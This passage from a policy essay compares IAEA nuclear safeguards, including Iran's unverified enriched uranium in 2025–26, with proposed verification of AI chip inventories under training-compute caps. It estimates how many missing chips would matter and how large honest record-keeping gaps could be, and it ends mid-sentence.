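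The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) summarises Grossi's answer. The agency concluded that three of the sites, Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme", and that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from it at a fourth, Turquz-Abad, from 2009 to 2018. Nobody outside Iran seems to know where that material or equipment is now. The agency also linked the four sites to uranium that was unaccounted for at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared research facility. The institute, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, says the agency had not publicly made this direct link before.

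Whether the missing uranium went to the undeclared sites matters more than how much it weighed. A discrepancy in a laboratory's accounts could be a bookkeeping mistake, and a few particles at a warehouse could be contamination. But if the uranium went to those sites, it was part of something Iran had hidden from inspectors for years. A rule to ignore everything below one SQ could lead inspectors to dismiss each piece of evidence before they saw how the pieces were connected.

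Iran disputed the agency's impartiality and said its security services had found further signs that sabotage or a malicious act had contaminated the sites. Sabotage could explain particles at a site, but it doesn't readily explain a gap in a laboratory's accounts. Iran also complained that the report discussed its 60% enriched uranium, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't prohibit and which inspectors were monitoring at the time. That complaint was fair, because the agency knew where the uranium was and had measured nearly all of it.

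The Board nevertheless adopted its resolution on 12 June 2025. Two consecutive paragraphs, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's report of June 2026, contain findings that don't give an amount of uranium. In the first, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly constituted non-compliance. In the second, it used Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the equivalent of paragraph 19 of the model, to find that the agency couldn't verify that there had been no diversion.

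### Ten significant quantities out of sight

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began. It estimates that Iran then had 9,040.5 kg of uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, and 834.4 kg in other forms. The agency lists only the upper limit of enrichment for each part of the hexafluoride stock, so the last two columns below show the most it could contain:

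| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | SQs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

An SQ of high enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so at 60% enrichment it weighs about 42 kg. The stock at up to 20% shows how much an SQ count can depend on a category boundary. It amounts to 1.5 SQs if it is enriched to exactly 20%, which counts as high enriched uranium, but only half an SQ if it is slightly below 20%, which counts as low enriched uranium.

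Measurement error is a minor issue here. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. The unverified 8 kg contains less than 5 kg of uranium-235, or about a fifth of an SQ. But no one can calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) without a closing stock, and inspectors can't measure that without seeing the material. The MUF of this uranium is therefore unknown rather than zero.

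In 2001 the IAEA's goal was to detect an abrupt diversion of unirradiated high enriched uranium within one month. By mid-November 2026, it had gone 17 months without checking this stock. The IAEA (2025) described its timeliness goals as performance targets for the frequency and intensity of its work. It also said that the longer it couldn't verify the material, the greater the risk that it couldn't give an assurance. By this account, confidence declines gradually, and a missed deadline doesn't in itself show that a state has diverted anything.

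Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025. In September it agreed on inspection procedures with the agency in Cairo, but ended the agreement in November. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60%. Such images can justify a request for an inspection, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site, which would be nearly five SQs. The location of a similar amount is even less certain.

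Iran says that inspectors can't safely enter the bombed sites. This is plausible for a collapsed tunnel or a damaged enrichment hall, but Iran's safeguards agreement still requires it to send a written report on the affected plants and their material "without delay". Damage from the June 2025 attacks also doesn't explain the lack of access elsewhere. The agency counted 13 declared facilities that those attacks had not affected, three of them at the Bushehr nuclear power station, but its inspectors reached only Bushehr in the period covered by Grossi's June 2026 report. Safety may have been a real concern at the other sites too, because new American and Israeli attacks had begun on 28 February 2026.

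On 9 September 2026, the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The resolution cited the June 2025 finding and a June 2026 resolution that told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. According to ABP Live, the Board had already put off the report three times. The Security Council is still unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure.

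Grossi reported again on 13 November that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency had also lost track of the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched hexafluoride. Iran had argued the week before that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatened to attack it. The agency holds that nothing can suspend the safeguards agreement, though Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that it called the situation created by the attacks "unprecedented".

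Grossi discussed the report with the Board on 18 November and proposed gradual technical steps to bring inspectors back. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material since June 2025* (2026) reports that he was also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never inspected. In June, the agency said it didn't know the plant's precise location. An inspection plan based only on the weight of missing uranium would leave out a plant that could enrich the material further.

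### What a fixed rule would have done

Suppose the Board had to report a state to the Security Council whenever at least one SQ was unaccounted for, and had to ignore anything smaller. Suppose also that, for high enriched uranium, the duty to report began once inspectors had been unable to verify the material for a month. The table applies this rule to the missing drums in Libya, the shortfall at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant and the two problems in Iran.

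| Case | Amount | Result under the rule | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2023 | About a quarter of an SQ | No action | Inspectors found that the drums were missing |
| Tokai, 2003 | 206 kg of plutonium (about 26 SQs), later reduced to 59 kg | Report to the Security Council | The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted material |
| Iran's undeclared sites, 2025 | Traces | No action | The Board found non-compliance |
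| Iran's 60% stock, from June 2025 | About 10 SQs | Report in July 2025 | The Board reported Iran in September 2026 |

The rule would have sent Japan to the Security Council over the shortfall at Tokai, which the Japanese government could mostly explain. It would also have left out the evidence that Iran had run a hidden programme, which was probably the most important thing inspectors learned in any of these cases before the 2025 war.

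The rule looks better for Iran's enriched stock. It would have required a report nearly 14 months earlier and spared the Board repeated arguments over timing. An early report might have strengthened the agency's authority, but it might also have prevented the Cairo agreement, which at least gave inspectors a procedure for returning. The agreement failed anyway, so delaying the report achieved very little.

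The amounts don't predict the responses, but the state's cooperation does somewhat better. Japan gave inspectors access to samples, while Iran refused them access to the sites that mattered most. But Japan is an American ally and Iran an American adversary, and four cases can't separate the effect of cooperation from that of politics. A sensible compromise would be for one SQ to trigger a prompt public explanation and for the Board to decide the verdict. The Board would then find it harder to delay, and a state with an innocent explanation could give it before being accused of making a bomb.

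### Whether anyone has tried to divert a significant quantity

In a 2023 study of how nuclear verification might inform AI treaties, Mauricio Baker found no known attempt to divert an SQ from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material.

Supporters of the SQ can argue that governments have avoided this route because they expect to be caught. Critics can answer that a government may prefer an undeclared site where no inspector is looking, or that inspectors may have missed an attempt. A missed attempt is hard to dismiss completely at a large reprocessing plant, where accounting alone could fail to detect the loss of many SQs. Baker's finding is compatible with all three explanations, so it gives only modest support to the detection goals.

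Events in Iran since then haven't disproved the finding. No public evidence shows that Iran has diverted its 60% uranium to a weapon, and some or all of it may still be where it was in June 2025. But outsiders can no longer rule out a diversion of ten SQs. If Iran did move the material, it didn't have to evade random checks of cans, because the inspectors had left the country.

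## How many missing AI chips would be enough for a prohibited training run

The IAEA can express its significant quantity (SQ) in kilograms because a bomb needs a certain weight of plutonium. A training run instead needs a certain amount of computing, which a few chips can supply slowly or many chips quickly. An inspector who finds chips missing can therefore judge how serious the loss is by working out how long those chips would take to complete a prohibited run.

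### From a training cap to a number of chips

The calculation is a single division:

N = H / (a × u × T)

Let *H* be the amount of computing, in FLOP, at which a training run breaks the agreement. Let *a* be the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second, and *u* the share of that speed the chip achieves during training. Let *T* be the time available, in seconds, and *N* the number of chips needed to finish the run in that time.

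If the cap on a training run is 10^24 FLOP, about 322 H100s could reach it in 90 days. This assumes each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second and achieves 40% of it. At that rate, one chip performs roughly 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), or about 1/322 of the cap.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for governments to monitor large training runs. It uses the same calculation without u, assuming that chips run at full speed, which is the cautious choice for a verifier who doesn't know how skilled a violator is. By its figures, 10 H100s could do the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a year, and 82 could do the same for PaLM, a larger Google model from 2022. At 40% of peak speed, the numbers rise to about 25 and 203.

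The chip's speed is the most certain of the inputs. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so rounding this to 10^15 changes N by only about 1%. u is less certain because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips, and how long it waits depends on the network and the engineers' skill. Scher and colleagues describe 50% as "realistic but optimistic" for training at 8-bit precision, so 40% is a reasonable working figure for an ordinary run.

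Arithmetic precision can affect the number of chips needed more than utilisation does. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. At 8 bits and 50% utilisation, it would do 10^15 FLOP per second, two and a half times the rate in the example, and the 90-day run would need only 129 chips. The draft agreement counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who uses lower precision also reaches the cap sooner. Shavit's assumption of full speed at 16 bits also gives 129 chips. For a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, N is probably between 129 and 322.

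### The caps in published proposals

The choice of H makes far more difference, because published proposals put the cap at levels that differ by a factor of 1,000.

The lowest threshold is the 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Their institute, MIRI, explained in a separate post that it would have preferred to limit what an AI system can do, but developers learn that only after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, so MIRI set the threshold below models that it considers safe, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that even this would be a gamble. The draft also sets a stricter cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement.

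The figure of 10^25 FLOP comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for pausing large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit, but that paper gives it only as an example of an initial ceiling, above which a run would attract closer scrutiny.

Two other plans from 2025 would allow much larger runs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, both *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25.

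The table applies the formula to each cap, with a = 10^15 and u = 0.4:

| Training cap | Proposal | H100-equivalents for a 30-day run | For a 90-day run | For a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (further training only) | Scher and colleagues | 96 | 32 | 8 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 965 | 322 | 79 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 9,645 | 3,215 | 793 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 964,500 | 321,500 | 79,300 |

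A loss of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be three times the 90-day threshold under the cap of 10^24, but only 0.3% of the threshold under the cap of 10^27. Negotiators would therefore largely decide how many missing chips are too many when they chose the cap, perhaps without realizing it.

The caps could also all be too high. One reader of MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough to build superintelligence. A single H100 at full speed could perform that much computation in little more than a day, so no inventory could protect against such a training run. The reader sensibly concluded that an agreement should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

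A limit on processing speed is easier to translate into chips, because it doesn't depend on how long the chips run. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Miotti and colleagues would prohibit speeds above 10^19 FLOP a second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre would allow ten times that speed, though his limit applies to running trained models. Under the plan by Miotti and colleagues, 10,000 missing chips working together could break the speed limit immediately, although they would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The inspector's chip threshold would therefore be much lower under the speed limit than under the training cap.

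Governments have put compute thresholds into law, but to impose extra duties on developers rather than to prohibit training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, also had a threshold for hardware. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a commentary by the American law firm Fenwick, describes the order as placing reporting duties on data centres with fast networks and a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. As of late 2026, no government or treaty in force appears to have adopted any of the four training caps in the table or specified how many missing chips would be a serious matter.

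### How many chips are "many"

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) includes an appendix that sets two goals for inspectors verifying a state's chip accounts. They should establish that there are not "many" advanced AI chips at undeclared locations, and that not many of the chips at declared locations lack the design features the agreement requires. The paper does not define "many", which is reasonable in a paper about methods, but inspectors would need a number to act on these goals.

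He added in a footnote that "many" should mean a smaller number in each of the two checks than in the agreement as a whole, because a state could stay just below the limit in both. If 322 chips are enough for a prohibited run, a state with 200 hidden chips and 200 altered ones has enough, although each group is below 322.

In another appendix, Baker estimated the cost of inspections by assuming that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. He warned that his estimates were extremely rough. For comparison, he noted that Google had trained PaLM on about 6,000 chips for two months, equivalent to 1,000 chips for a year. If Baker's chips were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they would perform between 1.3 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. His assumption is therefore close to the most permissive of the later proposals, and more than a hundred times too high for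 the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### Nuclear terms and their counterparts

The main parts of the IAEA's method each have a rough equivalent for chips:

| Nuclear safeguards | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | N, the number of chips that could complete a prohibited run in time T |
| Uranium-235 content | H100-equivalents |
| Allowance for material lost in processing | Utilisation, u |
| Conversion time | Length of the training run, T |
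| Timeliness goal | A detection time shorter than T |

Inspectors need to know the type of missing chips as well as their number, just as they need to know the enrichment of missing uranium as well as its weight. For example, 400 chips that are each a quarter as fast as an H100 amount to 100 H100-equivalents, while 100 newer chips that are each two and a half times as fast as an H100 amount to 250.

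This conversion leaves out memory speed and the connections between chips, which Al Ramiah and colleagues point out also limit how much of the theoretical computing power a developer can use. They still prefer FLOP as the trigger because the other measures are complicated and vary too much between systems. Scher and colleagues partly correct for these omissions by adding a memory test. Under their draft, a group of chips needs monitoring if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), even if its computing speed is lower.

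Imperfect utilisation raises the threshold for chips, as processing losses do for nuclear material. N is larger than H / (a × T) because a developer wastes some of the chips' time. In both cases the verifier has to guess how much the violator will waste, and overestimating the waste makes the threshold too high.

Like the conversion time, T assumes that the violator already has a building with power and cooling, a network, the training data and working code. In practice, someone who took 322 chips would probably need some weeks to install them and make them work together. That would give inspectors extra time, but a cautious agency wouldn't count on it.

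If 322 chips disappear and inspectors find out 30 days later, governments then have 60 days before a run of 10^24 FLOP could finish. That is much longer than the entire conversion time for plutonium metal, which is 7 to 10 days.

The advantage shrinks if more chips are missing. A violator with 3,220 chips would finish the same run in nine days, and a monthly check would come three weeks too late. By contrast, a state that takes ten times as much plutonium gets more bombs, but it doesn't get the first one any sooner.

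### Where the comparison fails

The number of missing chips that would be enough depends on how long the violator can run them, because a violator with a tenth of the chips can complete the same training run in ten times as long. At 40% utilisation, 32 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half years. The IAEA can define an SQ without specifying a time period because a state with 1 kg of plutonium can't turn it into 8 kg by waiting.

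Very long training runs are difficult, which puts a practical limit on how few chips would be enough. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, partly because reaching 10^24 FLOP on that many chips would take about two years, even at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. MIRI calls this unprecedentedly long and thinks somebody might detect the run before it finished. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the run would take about five years.

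Shavit also argues that a violator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Under his scheme, inspectors repeatedly check a selection of an owner's chips, so a longer run gives them more chances to find one that took part. He calculated that stretching the run improves the violator's chance of escape by less than 5%. His argument depends on the chips staying in the inventory, where inspectors can examine them. Repeated visits also give inspectors more chances to notice that chips are missing, but this helps only if somebody follows up. If inspectors dismiss a shortfall of 30 chips as too small to matter each time they visit, the violator can keep using those chips until the run is finished.

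Another difference is that a training run doesn't consume the chips. A state that makes a bomb from 8 kg of plutonium needs another 8 kg for the next one. The same 322 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP every 90 days, or four in a year.

Inspectors learn less from finding missing chips than from finding missing plutonium. If a plant finds a mislaid container with the full 8 kg of plutonium inside, nobody has used that plutonium in a weapon. But 322 mislaid chips may have been used to train a model for the last three months, so even after a company finds them and the count is correct again, inspectors would need evidence of how they were used while missing.

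Shavit's scheme might provide some evidence of what missing chips were used for. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a trace of the model in memory, and inspectors could later compare these traces with the owner's account of its training runs. They would also check the chips for tampering, since an owner with physical control of a chip can defeat its software protections. But many chips already sold lack the security features that the scheme needs, so their absences may stay unexplained.

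Violators can also pool the chips they take. If five companies are each missing 70 chips, the combined 350 exceed the 90-day threshold for 10^24 FLOP, though each company's loss is far below it. Shavit was particularly concerned about governments, because a government could order several firms to contribute to a shared run. He suggested that an international verifier treat all chip owners as a single owner with access to all the world's chips, but acknowledged that this would require many more inspections.

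Plutonium from different sites has to be brought together to make a bomb, but chips in different places can increasingly train the same model over ordinary connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which distributed training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced a comparable model. Fenwick points out that the hardware threshold in the American executive order applied to single data centres, so developers who spread a run over several smaller ones might never have triggered it. A chip threshold would have the same gap if it applied to each building or each company separately.

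The most serious difference is that recovering stolen plutonium before anyone builds a weapon solves the problem, whereas recovering chips after a prohibited run doesn't remove the trained model. The model is a file of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Shavit notes that once a violator has completed the run, people could copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Inspectors therefore can't know how many copies exist. Late detection would still allow governments to punish the violator, which may deter others.

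A violator could also start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of which anyone could download. Improving such a model takes much less computing than creating it did, which is why the draft has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training. At that cap, N is 32 chips running for 90 days, or 8 running for a year. The violator would be like a state with centrifuges and a stock of low enriched uranium, for which most of the enrichment work is already done.

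### Why the threshold needs a time as well as a number

300 chips would finish the same run in 96 days instead of the 90 that 322 chips would take, so a rule that treats 322 missing chips as serious but not 300 would make little sense. The drafter has to choose T, and should base it on how quickly inspectors can detect a loss and how quickly governments can act.

Suppose inspectors take at most D days to notice that chips are missing, and governments then need R days to stop the run. Any group of chips that could finish within D + R days is too large to ignore. The threshold is therefore

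N = H / (a × u × (D + R))

with D + R converted to seconds. With the same speed and utilisation as before, the formula gives:

| Detection time (D) | Response time (R) | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 322 | 3,215 | 321,500 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 161 | 1,608 | 160,800 |
| 1 year | 90 days | 64 | 636 | 63,600 |

When inspections are slow, fewer missing chips are enough, because a smaller group of chips has time to finish a prohibited training run before anyone acts. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg regardless of how often inspectors visit.

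Response time matters as much as detection time. If governments took roughly three years to respond to missing chips, as they did with Iran from 2003 to 2006, about 26 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in that time, even if inspectors noticed the loss on the first day.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each state to update its register of chips at least every 90 days. If 322 chips disappeared just after one update and nobody noticed until the next, they could have finished a prohibited run by then. But owners must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities, so they would probably notice an empty rack well before the next update.

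A drafter could also combine the number of chips and the time into a single unit, the H100-day, which is the work one H100 does in a day. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-days. Shavit lists the sizes of past training runs in the same unit, although he assumes full utilisation. Inspectors could multiply the number of missing H100-equivalents by the days since they were last verified. For example, 50 H100-equivalents missing for 200 days could have done 10,000 H100-days of work, or about a third of a prohibited run.

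Such a running total would address several of the problems above. Inspectors could add up small losses from different owners, and the days a chip was missing would stay in the total after it was returned. A small shortfall would also count for more the longer it lasted, which isn't possible with a fixed number of missing chips. The total would nearly always overstate the danger, because it assumes that every missing chip ran continuously on the same prohibited project, when most may be broken or in storage. It measures the most a violator could have done, so it is better suited to deciding which gaps to investigate first than to proving a violation.

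### How much margin to add

The figures so far assume a violator of average skill, but a cautious drafter would probably start by assuming a skilled one, who trains at 8-bit precision and keeps the chips busy half the time. This lowers the 90-day threshold for 10^24 FLOP from 322 chips to 129.

Baker's condition requires a second reduction. If hidden chips and altered chips could contribute to the same run, the total has to be divided between the checks for each. An equal split gives a threshold of about 64 missing chips.

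Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to catch a run before it finishes can set the target at a fraction of H. A drafter who has already included the response time in T shouldn't also use a fraction of H, because that would make the same allowance twice.

The cap may also contain a margin. MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer, since it expects models trained at that scale with current methods to be safe and wanted to leave room for improvements that would make each FLOP more effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise want a substantial safety margin when experts use tests of AI systems to set the cap, because the tests are still imprecise. If negotiators add a margin to H for danger and inspectors add another when they calculate N, the result may be much stricter than anyone intended. Publishing the two margins separately would help governments see how much of the threshold reflects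 the danger of the model and how much reflects doubt about the violator's methods.

There is also an argument that the threshold need not be precise, and that 300 chips would serve as well as 322. Research on how models improve with scale suggests that each doubling of computing brings only a modest gain, so Shavit thinks that failing to catch a run less than twice the permitted size may have limited consequences. By the same reasoning, a run slightly below the cap is nearly as dangerous as one slightly above it. Models have no physical boundary at 10^24 FLOP comparable to the critical mass of plutonium.

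The margins are practical under the more permissive caps. At 10^27 FLOP, the two reductions lower the 90-day threshold from 321,500 chips to about 64,000, which is still a very large number to lose. At 10^24 FLOP, the threshold falls to 64 chips, which would fit in eight standard servers. For further training of an existing model, where the cap is 10^23 FLOP, the same reductions leave about six chips, fewer than one eight-chip server holds. Under a rule that strict, almost any gap in a large data centre's inventory would count as a possible violation, even if it came from wrongly entered serial numbers.

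## How large a shortfall in a chip inventory could be honest error

Inspectors can count chips one by one, so measurement error can't explain a gap in a chip inventory. If a register lists 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,990, either ten chips are somewhere else or the register is wrong. This can easily happen without wrongdoing. Chips fail and go back to the manufacturer, sit in boxes as spares, travel between sites, or go to a new owner or a scrap dealer, and somebody has to record each change. The size of the gap that honest error could produce depends mainly on how well people keep records.

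### How a chip can seem to be missing

Suppose a technician sends a failed chip to the manufacturer and fits a spare, but nobody updates the register. Inspectors who check serial numbers will find the old chip missing, although the data centre still has the right number of chips. The same check would also reveal that someone had taken a fast chip and left a slow one in its slot. Counting the chips would reveal neither the mistake nor the theft.

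A chip can also be in its rack but invisible to software. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days at a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs (most AI chips are GPUs, processors first designed for graphics). In two of the 17 failures there, a GPU lost contact with its server, a fault that normally requires a restart. Two failures are too few for a reliable rate, but at that rate a stock of a million chips would have about 70 such failures a day. An inspector who relied on chips reporting over a network would count each affected chip as missing until someone restarted its server, so somebody has to look inside the racks.

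Spares cause the same problem on a larger scale. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster, nearly 5%, were spares. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors at Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. They projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. The owner of a million chips could easily have 50,000 in reserve, and a network count would miss any that were still in boxes.

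### How often chips fail and leave the building

Operators publish a good deal about interrupted training runs but much less about how many chips they replace. The largest owners probably know the number. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for both its Nvidia and its AMD chips. An agreement could require owners to report this rate, which would be more useful to inspectors than the number of interruptions.

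Counting each interruption of a training job as a lost chip would greatly overstate losses. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a million chips in 125,000 eight-chip servers would have about 105,000 interruptions a year, equal to about a tenth of the stock. Only 32% of Meta's interruptions came from the GPUs' own memory, computing circuits or temperature control. Others came from software bugs, network cables and server maintenance.

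Many failed chips can also be put back into use immediately. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%. The remaining failures needed at least a reset, and only some would have required a new chip.

Direct evidence of replacements comes from small clusters. Lablup's operators replaced at least one of 504 GPUs in 55 days, which would be 1.3% a year if that period was typical. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports eight hardware failures in a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs, or 6.25%, but this may overstate GPU failures because it counts all the cluster's hardware. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as finding a much higher rate, with 2% to 5% of its hardware failing each month and many failures needing repair by the vendor.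 How much of that hardware was GPUs is also unclear.

Repairs can take weeks because outsiders often do them. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips in which repair time depended mainly on the outside servicing schedule. While a chip is away for repair, its absence is legitimate, but inspectors have only a document to explain it.

Good maintenance records would explain many of these absences. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs. Each ticket names the affected GPU, the type of fault and the date it occurred, so an inspector could match it to the serial number of an absent chip. But some tickets have no closing date, so they don't show whether the work was finished. Only 41% of the tickets concerned hardware faults, so a ticket alone doesn't show that a chip left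 the building.

### One year's discrepancy in a stock of a million chips

There is little public data on how often owners move, sell or scrap chips, or on how often they record these changes wrongly, so any estimate of the shortfall from honest error must rest partly on assumptions. The estimate here is for a declared stock of a million H100s. It assumes that in one year 3% of them fail and leave for repair or replacement, 5% move to another site or owner, and 5% are scrapped. It also assumes that staff have failed to record 1% of these changes when inspectors arrive, and that one in 10,000 register entries was wrong from the start.

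| Source of error | Chips affected | Share wrongly recorded | Chips that seem to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure and return | 30,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Transfer or resale | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| Scrapping | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| Mistakes in the original register | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Total | | | 1,400 |

Inspectors should therefore expect about 1,400 chips, or 0.14% of the stock, to seem missing even if nobody has taken any. Some of the transferred chips would turn up as surplus at their new sites if inspectors checked there too.

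Unlike MUF at a plutonium plant, which scatters around zero, this gap has an expected size of 1,400 chips, and a theft would add to it. Inspectors need to know how far an honest gap could exceed 1,400. If the mistakes were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 37, the square root of 1,400. But the 1% is a guess, and a careless procedure would affect thousands of records in the same way, as a badly calibrated instrument affects many measurements. If the 1% has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the standard deviation of the gap is about 650 chips.

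With a 5% false alarm probability, the alarm line would then be 1,400 + 1.645 × 650, or about 2,470 missing chips. The smallest theft that inspectors would detect with 95% probability is 3.29 × 650, or about 2,140 chips. The uncertainty of 650 chips is only 0.065% of the stock, compared with the 1% that the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, but it is still far too large if 322 missing chips are enough for a prohibited run.

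The expected gap is more sensitive to record-keeping than to breakdowns. Doubling the failure rate to 6% would add 300 chips to it, while doubling the share of wrong records would add 1,300. But if failures were so frequent that 2% of the chips left for repair each month, which is IBM's lower figure, the expected gap would rise to about 3,500.

The estimate leaves out chips that are away with correct paperwork. If 30,000 chips go out for repair each year and each is gone for 60 days, about 4,900 are away at any time. They cause no discrepancy, but inspectors can't see them. A violator could take several hundred chips and claim they were at the repair shop, so inspectors would need to visit the shop or check its records.

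Baker suggests several ways to limit such excuses. His hypothetical agreement would allow AI chips only at chip factories, data centres, storage sites and sites that destroy chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. Sites might have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that an operator couldn't always say that the chip an inspector wanted had just left. Inspectors would watch old chips being destroyed, or owners would have to store them until they were obsolete. His list has no separate category for repair centres, but it would need one because thousands of chips would be under repair at once.

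### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors can test a register by picking serial numbers at random and asking the operator to produce those chips. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of picking at least one stolen chip from a stock of a million. The last two columns below show how many stolen chips and how many honestly absent chips to expect in the sample, using the estimate of 1,400 honest absences.

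| Stolen chips | Checks for 90% detection | Honest absences in the sample | Stolen chips in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,215 | 716 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 322 | 7,125 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 134,000 | 188 | 2.1 |

Inspectors would make few checks at the higher thresholds. To test for the theft of 3,215 chips, enough for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, they would check less than 0.1% of the stock. To test for the theft of 16, the number that owners may keep outside monitored facilities under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would check more than 13%.

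The formula assumes that an absent chip is a sign of theft, as an empty plutonium can would be. But if 1,400 chips in a stock are absent through honest error, 716 checks have about a 63% chance of finding at least one absent chip even if nobody has stolen any. Inspectors could instead compare the number of absences they find with the number they expect from honest error, but finding 12 rather than 10 would be almost no evidence of theft. Detecting 322 stolen chips this way would take more than 100,000 checks and precise knowledge of the honest error rate.

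Tracing each missing chip takes much less work. After 7,125 checks, inspectors would have about 12 missing serial numbers to trace, two or three of which would belong to stolen chips if 322 had been stolen. For each one, they could ask the repair centre whether it had received the chip, ask the buyer to produce it, or ask the scrap dealer for proof that it was destroyed. Nobody can do this with plutonium, because a missing kilogram has no serial number. The method fails if the violator can forge the evidence, so inspectors have to get it from someone other than the owner.

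Inspectors should also spread their checks over many servers, because someone who wants 322 chips would probably take about 41 whole servers rather than one chip from each of 322. If inspectors check one chip in each of 7,125 servers, they still have a 90% chance of finding a theft. Checking all eight chips in each of 891 servers would take less time and cover just as many chips, but the chance would fall to about 25%.

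### Shavit's calculation of the number of inspectors

In 2023, Shavit published a well-known estimate of how many chips inspectors must examine to find one that took part in a forbidden training run. That is a separate problem from missing chips, since it can arise even if every chip is in its rack.

The evidence would come from the snapshots of a model that chips occasionally save under his scheme. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

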